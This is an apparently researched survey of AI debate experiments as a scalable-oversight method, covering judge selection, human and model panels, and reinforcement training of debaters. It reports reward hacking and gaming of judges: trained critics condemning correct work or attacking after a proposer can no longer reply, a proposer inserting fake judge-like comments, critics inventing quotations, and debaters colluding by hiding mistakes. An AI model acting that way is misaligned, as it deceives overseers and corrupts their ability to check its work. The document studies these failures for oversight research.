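Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, planned to address this by repeating Khan and colleagues' reading-comprehension experiment with a version of Llama that had no such training. Because of technical problems and lack of time, Fleming used GPT-4 Turbo for every role instead. On 40 questions, the judge was right 40% of the time without help, 82.5% after a debate and 85% when it could read the story. With consultancy, it was right 97.5% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer and 32.5% when the consultant defended the wrong one, an average of 65%.

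Fleming's debaters each wrote only one argument per turn, so the result supports Khan and colleagues' finding without relying on best-of-16 sampling. With only 40 questions, however, the margins of error are wide. The result also leaves the original question open. A model without instruction training might defend a false answer less reluctantly and concede less often, but it would probably be worse at following the rules of a debate. The researcher might have to give it example debates to continue instead of instructions. Even a successful test would not settle Khan and colleagues' concern about deception, because a model that hasn't been trained to be honest isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone.

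## How the choice of judge changes the result

The same debate can help one judge and mislead another. A judge must both follow the arguments and test them, and in two studies from 2026, judges differed in how they did this. One study compares model judges on problems whose answers a program can check, while the other gives the same debates to models and people.

### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives one debater, the proposer, a problem to solve. A second debater, the critic, reads the solution and either agrees or disagrees that it is right. Both can then write rebuttals, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) updated the study's results in June and added competition mathematics to its programming problems and logic puzzles.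 The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-2, which asks for the rule behind a set of coloured grids.

The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising right answers and for recognising wrong ones. Accuracy would make a judge that accepts every answer look better than it is. If 60.8% of the proposer's answers are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 37.8 out of 100. In the table, the stronger model in each pairing is both proposer and critic, and the weaker one is the judge.

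| Task | Debaters and judge | Full debate | Answer and criticism only | Consultancy | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 90.6 | 89.6 | 76.6 | 71.9 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 77.3 | 76.1 | 61.5 | 62.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 83.3 | 84.6 | 69.2 | 66.1 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 79.1 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 73.9 | 75.2 | 74.1 | 72.9 |
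| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 69.0 | 70.9 | 53.5 | 64.1 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 74.6 | 72.7 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 57.5 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 |

Opus, Gemini and the larger Qwen pairing did better with debate than with consultancy on every task they attempted. The smaller Qwen pairing never gained significantly from debate. The gpt-oss pairing gained on mathematics but not on code. Its judge did just as well when it saw only the answer, so the gain reflects poor results with consultancy more than a useful debate. On mathematics, every judge was less accurate with a consultant's explanations than with the answer alone. The researchers read the transcripts and found that consultancy often led judges to agree with wrong answers.

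Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. A critic can give the judge something concrete to check, such as an input on which a program fails. But the size of the gain depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pairing's lead over consultancy on code fell from about 14 points to 7.3.

A commenter on the post objected that F1 rewards a judge for dividing its verdicts more evenly between "right" and "wrong", which debate encourages. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting plain accuracy, which rose significantly in the same five rows of the table, by 2.5 to 10.9 points. The commenter also argued that a critic that is free to agree isn't an adversary, so the experiment tests an elaborate way of grading answers. The researchers accepted this and described their protocol as collaborative. Their results therefore don't show whether these judges could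 cope with a critic that had to attack right answers.

### Checking the criticism or repeating it

Two conditions have been proposed for a gain. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. The judge must also use the criticism to check the answer, rather than summarise the criticism and accept it.

In every pairing the paper tested, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but that wasn't enough for two of the pairings to gain anything on code. Those two lacked a critic that was clearly better than the judge at classifying answers. On the programming problems, gpt-oss-120B classified answers slightly worse than its judge did alone, and Qwen3.5-35B was only 0.7 points better than its judge.

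The researchers measured checking by looking through judges' correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. In debates, the judges that gained did this at least 91% of the time. gpt-oss-20B checked 67–82% of the time without a critic but only 16–31% with one. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. The critic's opinion apparently led these judges to stop checking for themselves.

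In the price example, suppose B is the critic and objects that 20% of 80 is 16, not 20. A judge that repeats the multiplication and a judge that relies on B's objection without checking it will both reject the claim that the price is "back where it began". If B had miscalculated, only the judge that repeated the multiplication could notice.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker than for the first. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiments can't separate their effects. A judge that only summarises might still gain from a much better critic, because copying the critic's better opinion would improve the judge's accuracy.

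The June figures suggest that something like this happened even among the judges that gained. The Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall of 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Problems that mislead a strong critic are probably hard for the judge too, which would explain part of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges mostly copied the critic's opinion, despite instructions to solve the problem themselves. They also found that the judges that gained ended up within three points of the critic's score, which is what copying would produce.

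If the judges were copying the critic, the researchers could have used the critic's opinion as the verdict and lost very little. Relying on the critic is fine for improving answers but poor for oversight, where nobody can assume that the critic is honest. The critic and judge also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may share blind spots. A judge from another family might check the critic more independently, but the June results don't include one.

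### What rebuttals add

In the pairings that gained, removing the rebuttals left the judges' verdicts unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases, according to the paper. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, the score was five points higher without them. The researchers therefore recommend a shorter protocol in which the proposer answers, an independent critic comments once and the judge decides. Extra rounds also seldom helped in the older reading-comprehension results.

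Rebuttals may be more useful to a judge that can't work out the answer alone. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested this while training debaters on a model judge's verdicts. The researchers switched off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts were then most accurate when the first debater could answer its opponent's criticism, less accurate when the exchange ended with the criticism, and least accurate when there was no opponent. The trained model's accuracy followed the same order. With an unrestricted judge, letting the first debater answer the criticism made no difference.

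A judge's weakness alone can't explain why rebuttals help, since Qwen3-4B was also a weak judge. A capable model with no room to reason may still recognise a good reply that a small model would miss. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

### When both debaters are wrong

In most of the experiments described so far, one of the two answers given to the judge is right, but this isn't guaranteed in ordinary use. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tested debate without that guarantee. Two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a program for the same task and then argued about their solutions. The judge, GPT-5-nano, could accept both programs, only one, or neither.

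When both programs were wrong, the judge was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after two separate consultancies. Across all the programming tasks, it accepted 90% of wrong programs after a debate, 39% after the consultancies and 30% when it saw only the programs. The researchers think this happens because a judge who reads two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one must be right. They also found early signs that judges tend to accept both answers.

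Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of the study's 16 conditions and better in only one. That condition used logic puzzles and a single proposer with a critic, and let debaters choose the best of four drafts for each speech. Debate scored 80.1% there to consultancy's 75.0%, but with one draft per speech it scored 72.6% to consultancy's 78.0%.

The contrast with the later study shows how much a judge's apparent ability depends on its task. By June, the researchers had dropped the version with two proposers, because debaters whose rewards depended only on their own answers had no reason to engage with each other. They had also moved to stronger models. Either change could explain the better results, and no experiment tested the two changes separately.

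### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues tested a wider range of judges in their 2026 study, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each development had ten narrower questions, each with one true and one false statement. Judges chose a statement, read three rounds of debate and chose again. The study's five human experiments included 507 people, and model judges made more than 75,000 decisions. The table shows the percentage of correct choices before and after a debate, for people and for models given no special instructions about what to believe.

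| Judge | Before | After | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85 | 90.40 | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93 | 95.96 | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84 | 91.33 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36 | 84.85 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26 | 78.95 | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | < .01 |

Consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side, made people more confident but didn't improve their accuracy, which went from 51.25% to 48.75%. It significantly lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.38% to 76.56%, and debate lowered it too. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B also became less accurate after debates, though not significantly.

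The human result is encouraging but less firm than the 16-point rise suggests. The percentages imply 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. Guessing between two statements gives 50% on average, so the group began well below chance, and its final score isn't reliably above 50%. If some judges had guessed badly the first time, guessing again would have raised the score even if the debate didn't help. Comparing the final scores of the debate and consultancy groups avoids this problem. The debate group scored about nine points higher, which could be chance in groups of this size.

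Results from other participants provide some support. One group judged a debate before discussing it with other people, and its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. The increase wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but low initial accuracy can't explain it. In a third group, which later discussed the question with two models, the debate raised accuracy by only four percentage points. Debate probably does help people on these questions, but the study can't show precisely how much.

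People were also right more often when they were confident after a debate. Across those who judged alone and those who later discussed the debate with others, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 74.0% of judgments made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An overseer could accept confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking.

### How much room a judge has to improve

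Comparing people with models is difficult because the models started out much more accurate, probably because they had read about the developments in training. A judge that is already right 85% of the time can gain at most 15 points but lose up to 85, while a judge near 50% can gain or lose about the same amount. GPT-5.2 removed a larger share of its errors than people did, with a 5.6-point rise in accuracy that removed 37% of its errors, compared with a 16.3-point rise that removed 28% for people.

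The researchers also tried to make the models' starting point closer to that of people. They used a system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation, to assign each judge either a true or a false general belief about the topic. This lowered the models' initial accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Debate then improved the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9.9 points and GPT-4o by 7.1, both significantly. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gained about one point each, and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 1.5.

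The models that gained from debate with assigned beliefs were different from the one that gained without assigned beliefs, which makes it hard to call any of them a good or bad judge in general. The study's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is also too sweeping, since three of the five larger models improved significantly in one condition or the other.

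A model with an assigned false belief is a poor substitute for a person who doesn't know the answer. Judges were instructed to answer from the assigned perspective but to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons, so a judge that stuck to a false belief may have been following the first part of the instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself most, but its accuracy when its assigned belief was false rose only from 3.5% to 20.2%.

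The size of the capability gap between judge and debaters might also explain the mixed results. Kenton and colleagues found that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues tentatively see a similar pattern, with Claude Sonnet 4 too close to the debaters and Gemma 3 4B too far below them. People don't fit this pattern well, because they gained from debate even though their gap from Claude Opus 4.5 is presumably the largest on these topics. Perhaps knowing little about a subject matters less than being unable to follow an argument about it, and a single measure of capability can't distinguish between the two.

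### Panels of judges

Several judges might correct one another's mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested this with people by combining existing individual judgments into group votes. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When more confident judges had more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards, the best human result in the study. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% when people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate.

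Panels of models gained less. Each panel had three or seven judges, each assigned a true or a false belief, with one belief held by one more judge than the other. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted independently, their accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% after the debate, which could be chance. Seven judges did no better than three. Extra judges help only if they make different mistakes, and copies with the same false belief tend to make the same mistakes.

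When panels of three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0%. Most of the loss came from panels in which the majority held the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. A lone dissenter could thus talk two correct judges out of their answer, although the dissenter usually gave way.

When judges in panels of three copies didn't have to agree, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time, even though the correct judges were more confident. The researchers see this as a possible challenge to the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute. The evidence is thin, because the difference wasn't significant after they controlled for confidence (p = .22). The false beliefs may also have been held more firmly than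 the true ones for reasons unrelated to argument.

Panels of different models did better than panels of copies of one model. In mixed panels of seven, correct minorities yielded to the majority 11.1% of the time and incorrect ones 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies, discussion lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different demographic persona, so the personas may explain some of the benefit. But the result fits the experiments with debaters, where a partner that made the same errors helped little.

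### Which protocols depend on the judge

Changing the judge affects some debate protocols much more than others. Chen and colleagues report that swapping the judge changed the average F2 score by 0.03 points in collaborative debate and by 22.88 in adversarial debate. The contrast is smaller in their ten-run averages, where exchanging the roles of GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B changed the collaborative score by 0.45 points and the adversarial score by 8.94. That exchange also changes which model argues first, so the judge may not account for all of the difference in scores.

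The researchers conclude that collaborative debates produce balanced transcripts that any competent judge can assess. But the choice of judge would have fairly little effect even if these transcripts were no better than adversarial ones, because the collaborative judge rules only on disputed responses, whereas the adversarial judge rules on all of them. Collaborative debate also sometimes flags nearly every response as faulty, which limits how much its score can vary.

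*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* kept the debaters the same while changing the judge, which allows a cleaner comparison. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Gemma 3 4B changed accuracy by an average of 12.6 points under adversarial debate and 1.6 points under disagreement resolution, across the six combinations of debaters and question collections. The judge has so little effect under disagreement resolution because the debaters have nearly always agreed before the judge rules.

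The paper also ranked judges by how many questions they could answer unaided, and compared their results with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the debaters. With the weakest judges, disagreement resolution beat adversarial debate by 6.3 points on average. With the two stronger groups, adversarial debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can get useful information from a conflict between debaters that only confuses weaker judges.

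A model's unaided accuracy is a rough guide to its judging ability, because models with similarly low unaided accuracy can differ greatly in how well they follow an argument. On the GPQA questions, GPT-4o-mini answered 24.6% correctly and Gemma 3 4B 26.2%, about what guessing among four options would give. After adversarial debates between GPT-4o and Claude on the same questions, GPT-4o-mini was right 63.9% of the time and Gemma 50.0%.

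Disagreement resolution, the cooperative protocol, is less sensitive to the choice of judge, so an overseer who used it wouldn't need to know how good the judge was. This is an advantage when the available judge is poor. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking as debaters and Gemma as judge, accuracy on GPQA was 46.8% after adversarial debate and 74.3% after disagreement resolution.

An independent judge may catch an error that both debaters make or conceal, but only if its own view affects the outcome. Suppose both debaters wrongly agree that a price is back where it began. A judge that can multiply could find the mistake, but it won't if it routinely accepts whatever the debaters agree on. Swapping the judge is therefore a useful test of any protocol. If the verdicts hardly change between a weak judge and a strong one, the judge is probably not doing much checking.

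### Order and style

Some differences between judges are unrelated to the quality of the arguments, such as a preference for the first or second position. Carro and colleagues prepared every debate in both orders so that this preference wouldn't favour either side. Elasky and colleagues always put the critic's speech after the proposer's when both wrote at the same time. If their judges favoured the last speaker, part of the critic's influence could come from its position.

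Judges also respond to tone, which debaters trained to win can learn to exploit. Chen and colleagues describe adversarial debaters who misled a judge with overconfident phrases such as "fundamentally flawed". The judges in the February experiments accepted wrong programs whose authors defended them confidently.

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, 2025) compared how models and people rate debate speeches. Larger models came close to individual human ratings in some respects, but their overall pattern of judging differed substantially. It would therefore be risky to use model judges in place of people in experiments. A debater that has learned to persuade a model may need different arguments to persuade a person, and a protocol that protects one kind of judge may not protect the other.

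## What happens when models are trained on the protocol

In most experiments, researchers prompted an already trained model to debate, and the verdict had no effect on the model. In training, the verdict becomes a reward, and the model changes in whatever way earns more reward. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 with this use in mind. Training is a harder test of a protocol than prompting because it can find winning tactics that no prompt asked for.

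### The training loop

The usual procedure is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and becomes more likely to repeat what was rewarded:

1. A program picks a question. It doesn't need to know the answer.
2. The model writes the debate, usually playing both sides under different prompts.
3. A judge reads the transcript and gives a verdict.
4. The program gives the two sides opposed rewards. If one side receives *r*, the other receives 1 − *r*.
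5. A learning algorithm adjusts the model so that text with a high reward becomes more likely.
6. The loop starts again with the updated model and the same judge.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, takes eight independent votes from the judge in step 3. If six votes favour one debater, that debater receives 0.75 and its opponent 0.25.

The prompt affects how a model behaves early in this training more than how it behaves at the end. The DeepMind researchers tried two prompts for the critic. In one, they called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. In the other, they asked it for the strongest evidence against the solution. Under both prompts, the critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved the same way under both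 prompts.

Once trained on debate, a model would normally answer questions without one, so measuring the accuracy of its own answers matters more than measuring the accuracy of the judge.

### When every attempt gets the same verdict

Many learning algorithms compare several attempts at the same turn. The model writes, say, eight solutions to one problem, and each solution's advantage is

advantage = its reward − the average reward of the group.

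The algorithm makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If five of eight solutions win, the average is 0.625, so each winner has an advantage of 0.375 and each loser has an advantage of −0.625. If all eight win or all eight lose, every score equals the average and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the verdicts, however much the solutions differ in quality.

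All eight attempts get the same verdict more often as one side comes to dominate. If each attempt wins independently with probability *p*, the chance of this is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸, which is less than 1% when *p* is 0.5, but 43% when it is 0.9 and 66% when it is 0.95.

Averaging several votes helps, because a solution with seven votes out of eight then scores lower than one with all eight. But some of these small differences will be noise in the judge's votes. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), which trains one model both to solve problems and to weigh conflicting answers, instead samples more questions than it needs and drops those on which all the attempts earned the same reward.

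Dropping such questions saves computation, but the model still learns nothing from them. Suppose a judge who can't multiply accepts all eight of A's arguments that the price in the earlier example is back where it began. All eight arguments get the same reward, so their advantages are zero, and training doesn't correct A's mistake whether or not the program drops the question.

### Training debaters on assigned sides

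*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported in 2024 that training debaters to win also made a judge more accurate, which an earlier attempt had failed to show. The debater was Llama 3 8B, which argued for assigned answers to questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The researchers first trained it to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. They then had it write two speeches at each turn, continued the debate from each one to the end, and trained it to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in its side.

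They also trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human judgments of earlier debates, then kept it fixed while they trained the debaters. Without this training, the judge was overconfident and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

In a tournament among versions of the debater saved at different stages of training, the win rate rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points across 433 questions, a small but statistically significant gain. Training a consultant in the same way made it more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

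The debaters and consultants also learned different habits. After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before. The trained consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of the material it quoted in its second speech repeated material from its first. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the same models, the order of the debaters' win rates was almost the same as before (a correlation of 0.98), but the order of the consultants' matched much less closely (0.51). This suggests that the consultants had learned to please one particular judge and the debaters had learned a more general skill, probably supplying evidence.

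One-round debates led to equally accurate verdicts, which is further evidence that replies contributed little in this study. Because the study trained the model to defend a false answer half of the time, it could show that better debaters help a judge, but not that debate training makes a model's own answers more truthful.

### A critic that learns to condemn correct work

Experiments from 2026 let the debater choose its answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses one of these as concurrent work. In that experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct played both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The researchers compared a short debate, which ended with the criticism, with a longer one, in which the proposer replied and the critic spoke last. The lower baseline was consultancy, which has no critic, and the upper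 baseline rewarded the proposer for matching the true answer.

The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debates finished between the two baselines, as the researchers had predicted. When Qwen itself was the judge, the four methods gave similar results, probably because this judge could already classify nearly all the solutions correctly.

Meanwhile, the judge's verdicts got worse. In the longer debate with Llama, they deteriorated sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, which is called judge hacking. It condemned every solution in harsh, emotive language. It also learned to call a solution correct in its first message and attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The Qwen judge's verdicts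 also got worse, but more slowly and less severely.

Answers improved even as the verdicts on them became less reliable. This is possible because training needs only a difference in reward between good and bad attempts. Suppose the judge rejects 90% of correct solutions and 98% of wrong ones. A correct solution is then five times as likely to win as a wrong one, so training still favors correct solutions. Progress would be slow, because most groups would contain only losing attempts, and it would stop if the judge began to reject everything.

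The researchers call their results signs of life and give several reasons for caution. The reported curves come from a single random seed, so another run might differ. The researchers worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, and they told the debaters to seek the truth without testing how much that instruction mattered. They also didn't test each part of the protocol separately, and their problems had clear answers, unlike the research tasks they want to use debate for.

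They propose two repairs. One is to have both sides write their final statements simultaneously. This would remove the critic's advantage of speaking last, but the critic would still get no reward for admitting that a solution is right. The other is to penalize the critic heavily whenever the proposer shows that a criticism is spurious. This would address the incentive problem, but someone has to decide whether the proposer's complaint is justified, and the same weak judge may be the only one available. The researchers are unsure whether such patches would produce a robust protocol or just expose subtler failures.

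### Debate as a defence against reward hacking

The DeepMind study had a more favourable result with stronger models. It tests whether a critic can prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the score is meant to measure. The risk is high in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where the reward is another model's assessment of an answer.

A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to solve problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of them itself. The proposer began slightly below this level and soon overtook the judge. The researchers compared four kinds of training:

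- The judge sees only the proposer's solution, as in ordinary RLAIF.
- The judge also sees a criticism.
- The judge sees a criticism and the proposer's rebuttal.
- A program compares the answer with the true one, and there is no judge.

The first three used true answers only to measure the results, not in training. The proposer and critic were the same model with different prompts, and both had private reasoning that the judge couldn't see.

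To detect hacking, the researchers tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of these and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.73. If the proposer learns to get 20 of the wrong solutions accepted instead of 5, the MCC falls to 0.19, while the proposer's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.90.

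Ordinary RLAIF followed this pattern. The reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and the proposer's accuracy peaked and then fell too. The proposer learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60% mark. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

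With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and the proposer's accuracy held near its peak. This stability matters because someone without the true answers couldn't tell when to stop training. Peak accuracy was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% for ordinary RLAIF. Training on true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary RLAIF and training on true answers.

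The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had really skipped. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, which won it a few votes but seldom a majority. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. The researchers therefore limited criticisms to between 50 and 150 words and penalised any excess. They believe that without such restrictions, judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training. But a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

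In the runs where the judge had little room to reason, adding a rebuttal raised the proposer's accuracy almost to the level it reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal. But the debates did not become more honest. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the proposer answered with capital letters and accusations of its own.

The researchers also prompted the proposer to give wrong answers. After training, it ignored this instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This shows how strongly rewards can override a prompt, but the researchers acknowledge that the test is mild. A model that had acquired a goal of misleading the judge in earlier training might not lose it so easily.

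### How much to conclude from the DeepMind result

Some of the delay in hacking under debate may come from slower learning, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. But slower learning alone wouldn't explain the higher peak. Later versions of the proposer and critic also stopped improving consistently on earlier ones, so the debaters seem to have reached a plateau rather than just learned more slowly.

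The two-point difference at the peak is less certain than the difference in stability. It pools three baseline runs with four debate runs that used different settings. The researchers also say that the reported 99.9% probability that debate is better is too high, because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

Other results suggest that the judge limits what a critic can learn. A critic trained on true answers learned to classify solutions well, but it improved only slowly when it was instead rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones but had trouble persuading the judge, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or rarely changed.

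Hacking may also generalize better than problem-solving skill. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, learning to solve them transferred poorly to new problems, but learning to persuade the judge transferred fairly well. A method for counting triangles is of little use in algebra, but the same phrase can fool the judge on both kinds of problem.

These results all concern mathematics with checkable answers. On subjective questions, where debate would be most useful, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

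### Does the critic have to learn too?

Training both sides is expensive and can become unbalanced, so a fixed critic would be more convenient if it worked equally well. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 without changing any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each criticism, for a total of more than 50,000 messages at a cost of about $500. Qwen3.6-35B, as judge, estimated the proposer's chance of winning each exchange.

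The researchers then simulated debaters of different skill by selecting from these messages. A best-of-*n* proposer draws *n* solutions and keeps the one with the highest chance of winning. From a pool of *N* solutions, it picks the one ranked *k*th from the bottom with probability

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single random draw. The critic keeps the criticism that most reduces the proposer's chance, and the proposer's scores account for this.

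On the programming problems, selecting solutions that the judge favored lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On formal proofs, a critic helped but a rebuttal hurt. On both tasks and on logic puzzles, using the critic's most effective messages instead of random ones made almost no difference, so most of the benefit came from having a critic at all.

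The DeepMind researchers reached the opposite conclusion, that it is essential to train the critic alongside the proposer, because a frozen critic did no better than ordinary RLAIF in their preliminary experiments. Both findings may be right for their own settings. Over many training steps, a proposer can learn tricks that work against a fixed critic on every problem, and a learning critic can respond to them. Best-of-*n* selection chooses separately for each question, so it can't reproduce this interaction. Arcadia Alignment also notes that its sampling was too noisy to detect a small benefit, that its main analysis used only 28 questions, and that a trained critic may become useful only once the proposer has learned to beat an untrained one.

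Its critics were also handicapped because, to save money, they wrote without private reasoning. They often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which gave the judge good reason to distrust the critics.

### Training a prover and an estimator

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator only has to give accurate probabilities, so it doesn't have the ordinary critic's incentive to condemn everything. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small Llama models on this protocol, using the same kind of story questions as the 2024 study. Stronger models, rather than people, checked the last claim. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on its squared error in every iteration and ran reinforcement learning on the prover only in every fifth.

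The data suggest that the models hardly learned anything. This explanation is simpler than the abstract's conclusion that the debaters settled into degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information. The prover's output stayed almost as close to the original model's as it was at the start of training, and its average reward remained mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without a clear trend. In a sample transcript, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, and the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the larger ones they were supposed to support.

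The main model had only 1 billion parameters and trained for at most 100 iterations, which allowed about 20 updates of the prover. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, though the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations. Guan and Hou nevertheless describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale. Their experiment can't establish this, because the model changed too little for the experiment to test the incentives. It does show a practical difficulty that the theory leaves out. The prover must be able to divide a claim sensibly before rewards can improve its strategy, and small models may not be able to do this.

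### What cooperative training would need

Researchers have tested the two main cooperative protocols, collaborative debate and disagreement resolution, only by prompting. Chen and colleagues still found overconfident claims in their collaborative debates and suggest training debaters on information gain instead of persuasion.

A simple version of this reward would compare the judge's probability for the right answer before and after a message:

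reward = log₂(probability after / probability before).

If B's calculation raises the judge's probability for "4% lower" from 60% to 86%, B's reward is about 0.5. If A's claim lowers that probability, A's reward is negative. The program needs the right answer to compute these rewards. If it used the judge's final verdict instead, it would again reward persuasion, because any message that moved the judge toward that verdict would earn a reward, whether or not it was true. Where the right answers are available, though, researchers can train a single model on them directly, without a debate. Cooperative training would be worth doing only if it taught models something more, such as habits of sharing evidence that carried over to questions nobody can check.

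The closest attempt at such a reward is *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026). One model plays every member of a team and earns separate rewards for sharing useful information, for requesting it and for its private answers. A program rewards parts of a message separately, so a useful fact earns credit even if the rest of the message is repetition. Early in training the model seldom asked useful questions, so the researchers had to add demonstrations. This method pools information rather than resolving a dispute, but it suggests that rewarding a model for informing others can work when a program can check the information.

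Other projects avoid rewarding the exchange itself. *MADA-RL* (2026) separately trains the models that propose answers, using a reward that counts accuracy twice as much as brevity. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) takes the safer approach of rewarding success at the task rather than agreement, in the expectation that agreement will follow.

When cooperative debaters share one reward, they might learn to collude against the judge without any plan to deceive, because staying silent about a mistake can earn more than pointing it out. Suppose A and B both earn 1 if the judge accepts their joint answer, and B notices that A has misread the second percentage, a mistake the judge has missed. Speaking up may make the judge doubt them both, whereas they get the full reward if B says nothing. Adversarial debate would instead reward B for exposing the mistake.

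Collusion can increase an agent's reward even when the reward depends on the truth. *PROVE* (2026) analyses agents that must accept or reject a partner's work and may have no evidence about it. An agent earns 1 for accepting correct work or rejecting wrong work, and loses 1 otherwise. If the work is correct with probability *p*, blind acceptance earns 2*p* − 1 on average and blind rejection earns 1 − 2*p*, so acceptance is better whenever *p* is above 1/2. The partner in these experiments was right 86–87% of the time, so an agent that followed the rules and refused to accept unsupported work usually learned that it had been wrong. Over many episodes, agents drifted toward accepting everything, and this change appeared in their private reflections on the feedback.

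A larger penalty for accepting wrong work helps less than one might expect. If wrong acceptance costs 1 + λ instead of 1, blind acceptance still pays when

*p* > (2 + λ) / (4 + λ).

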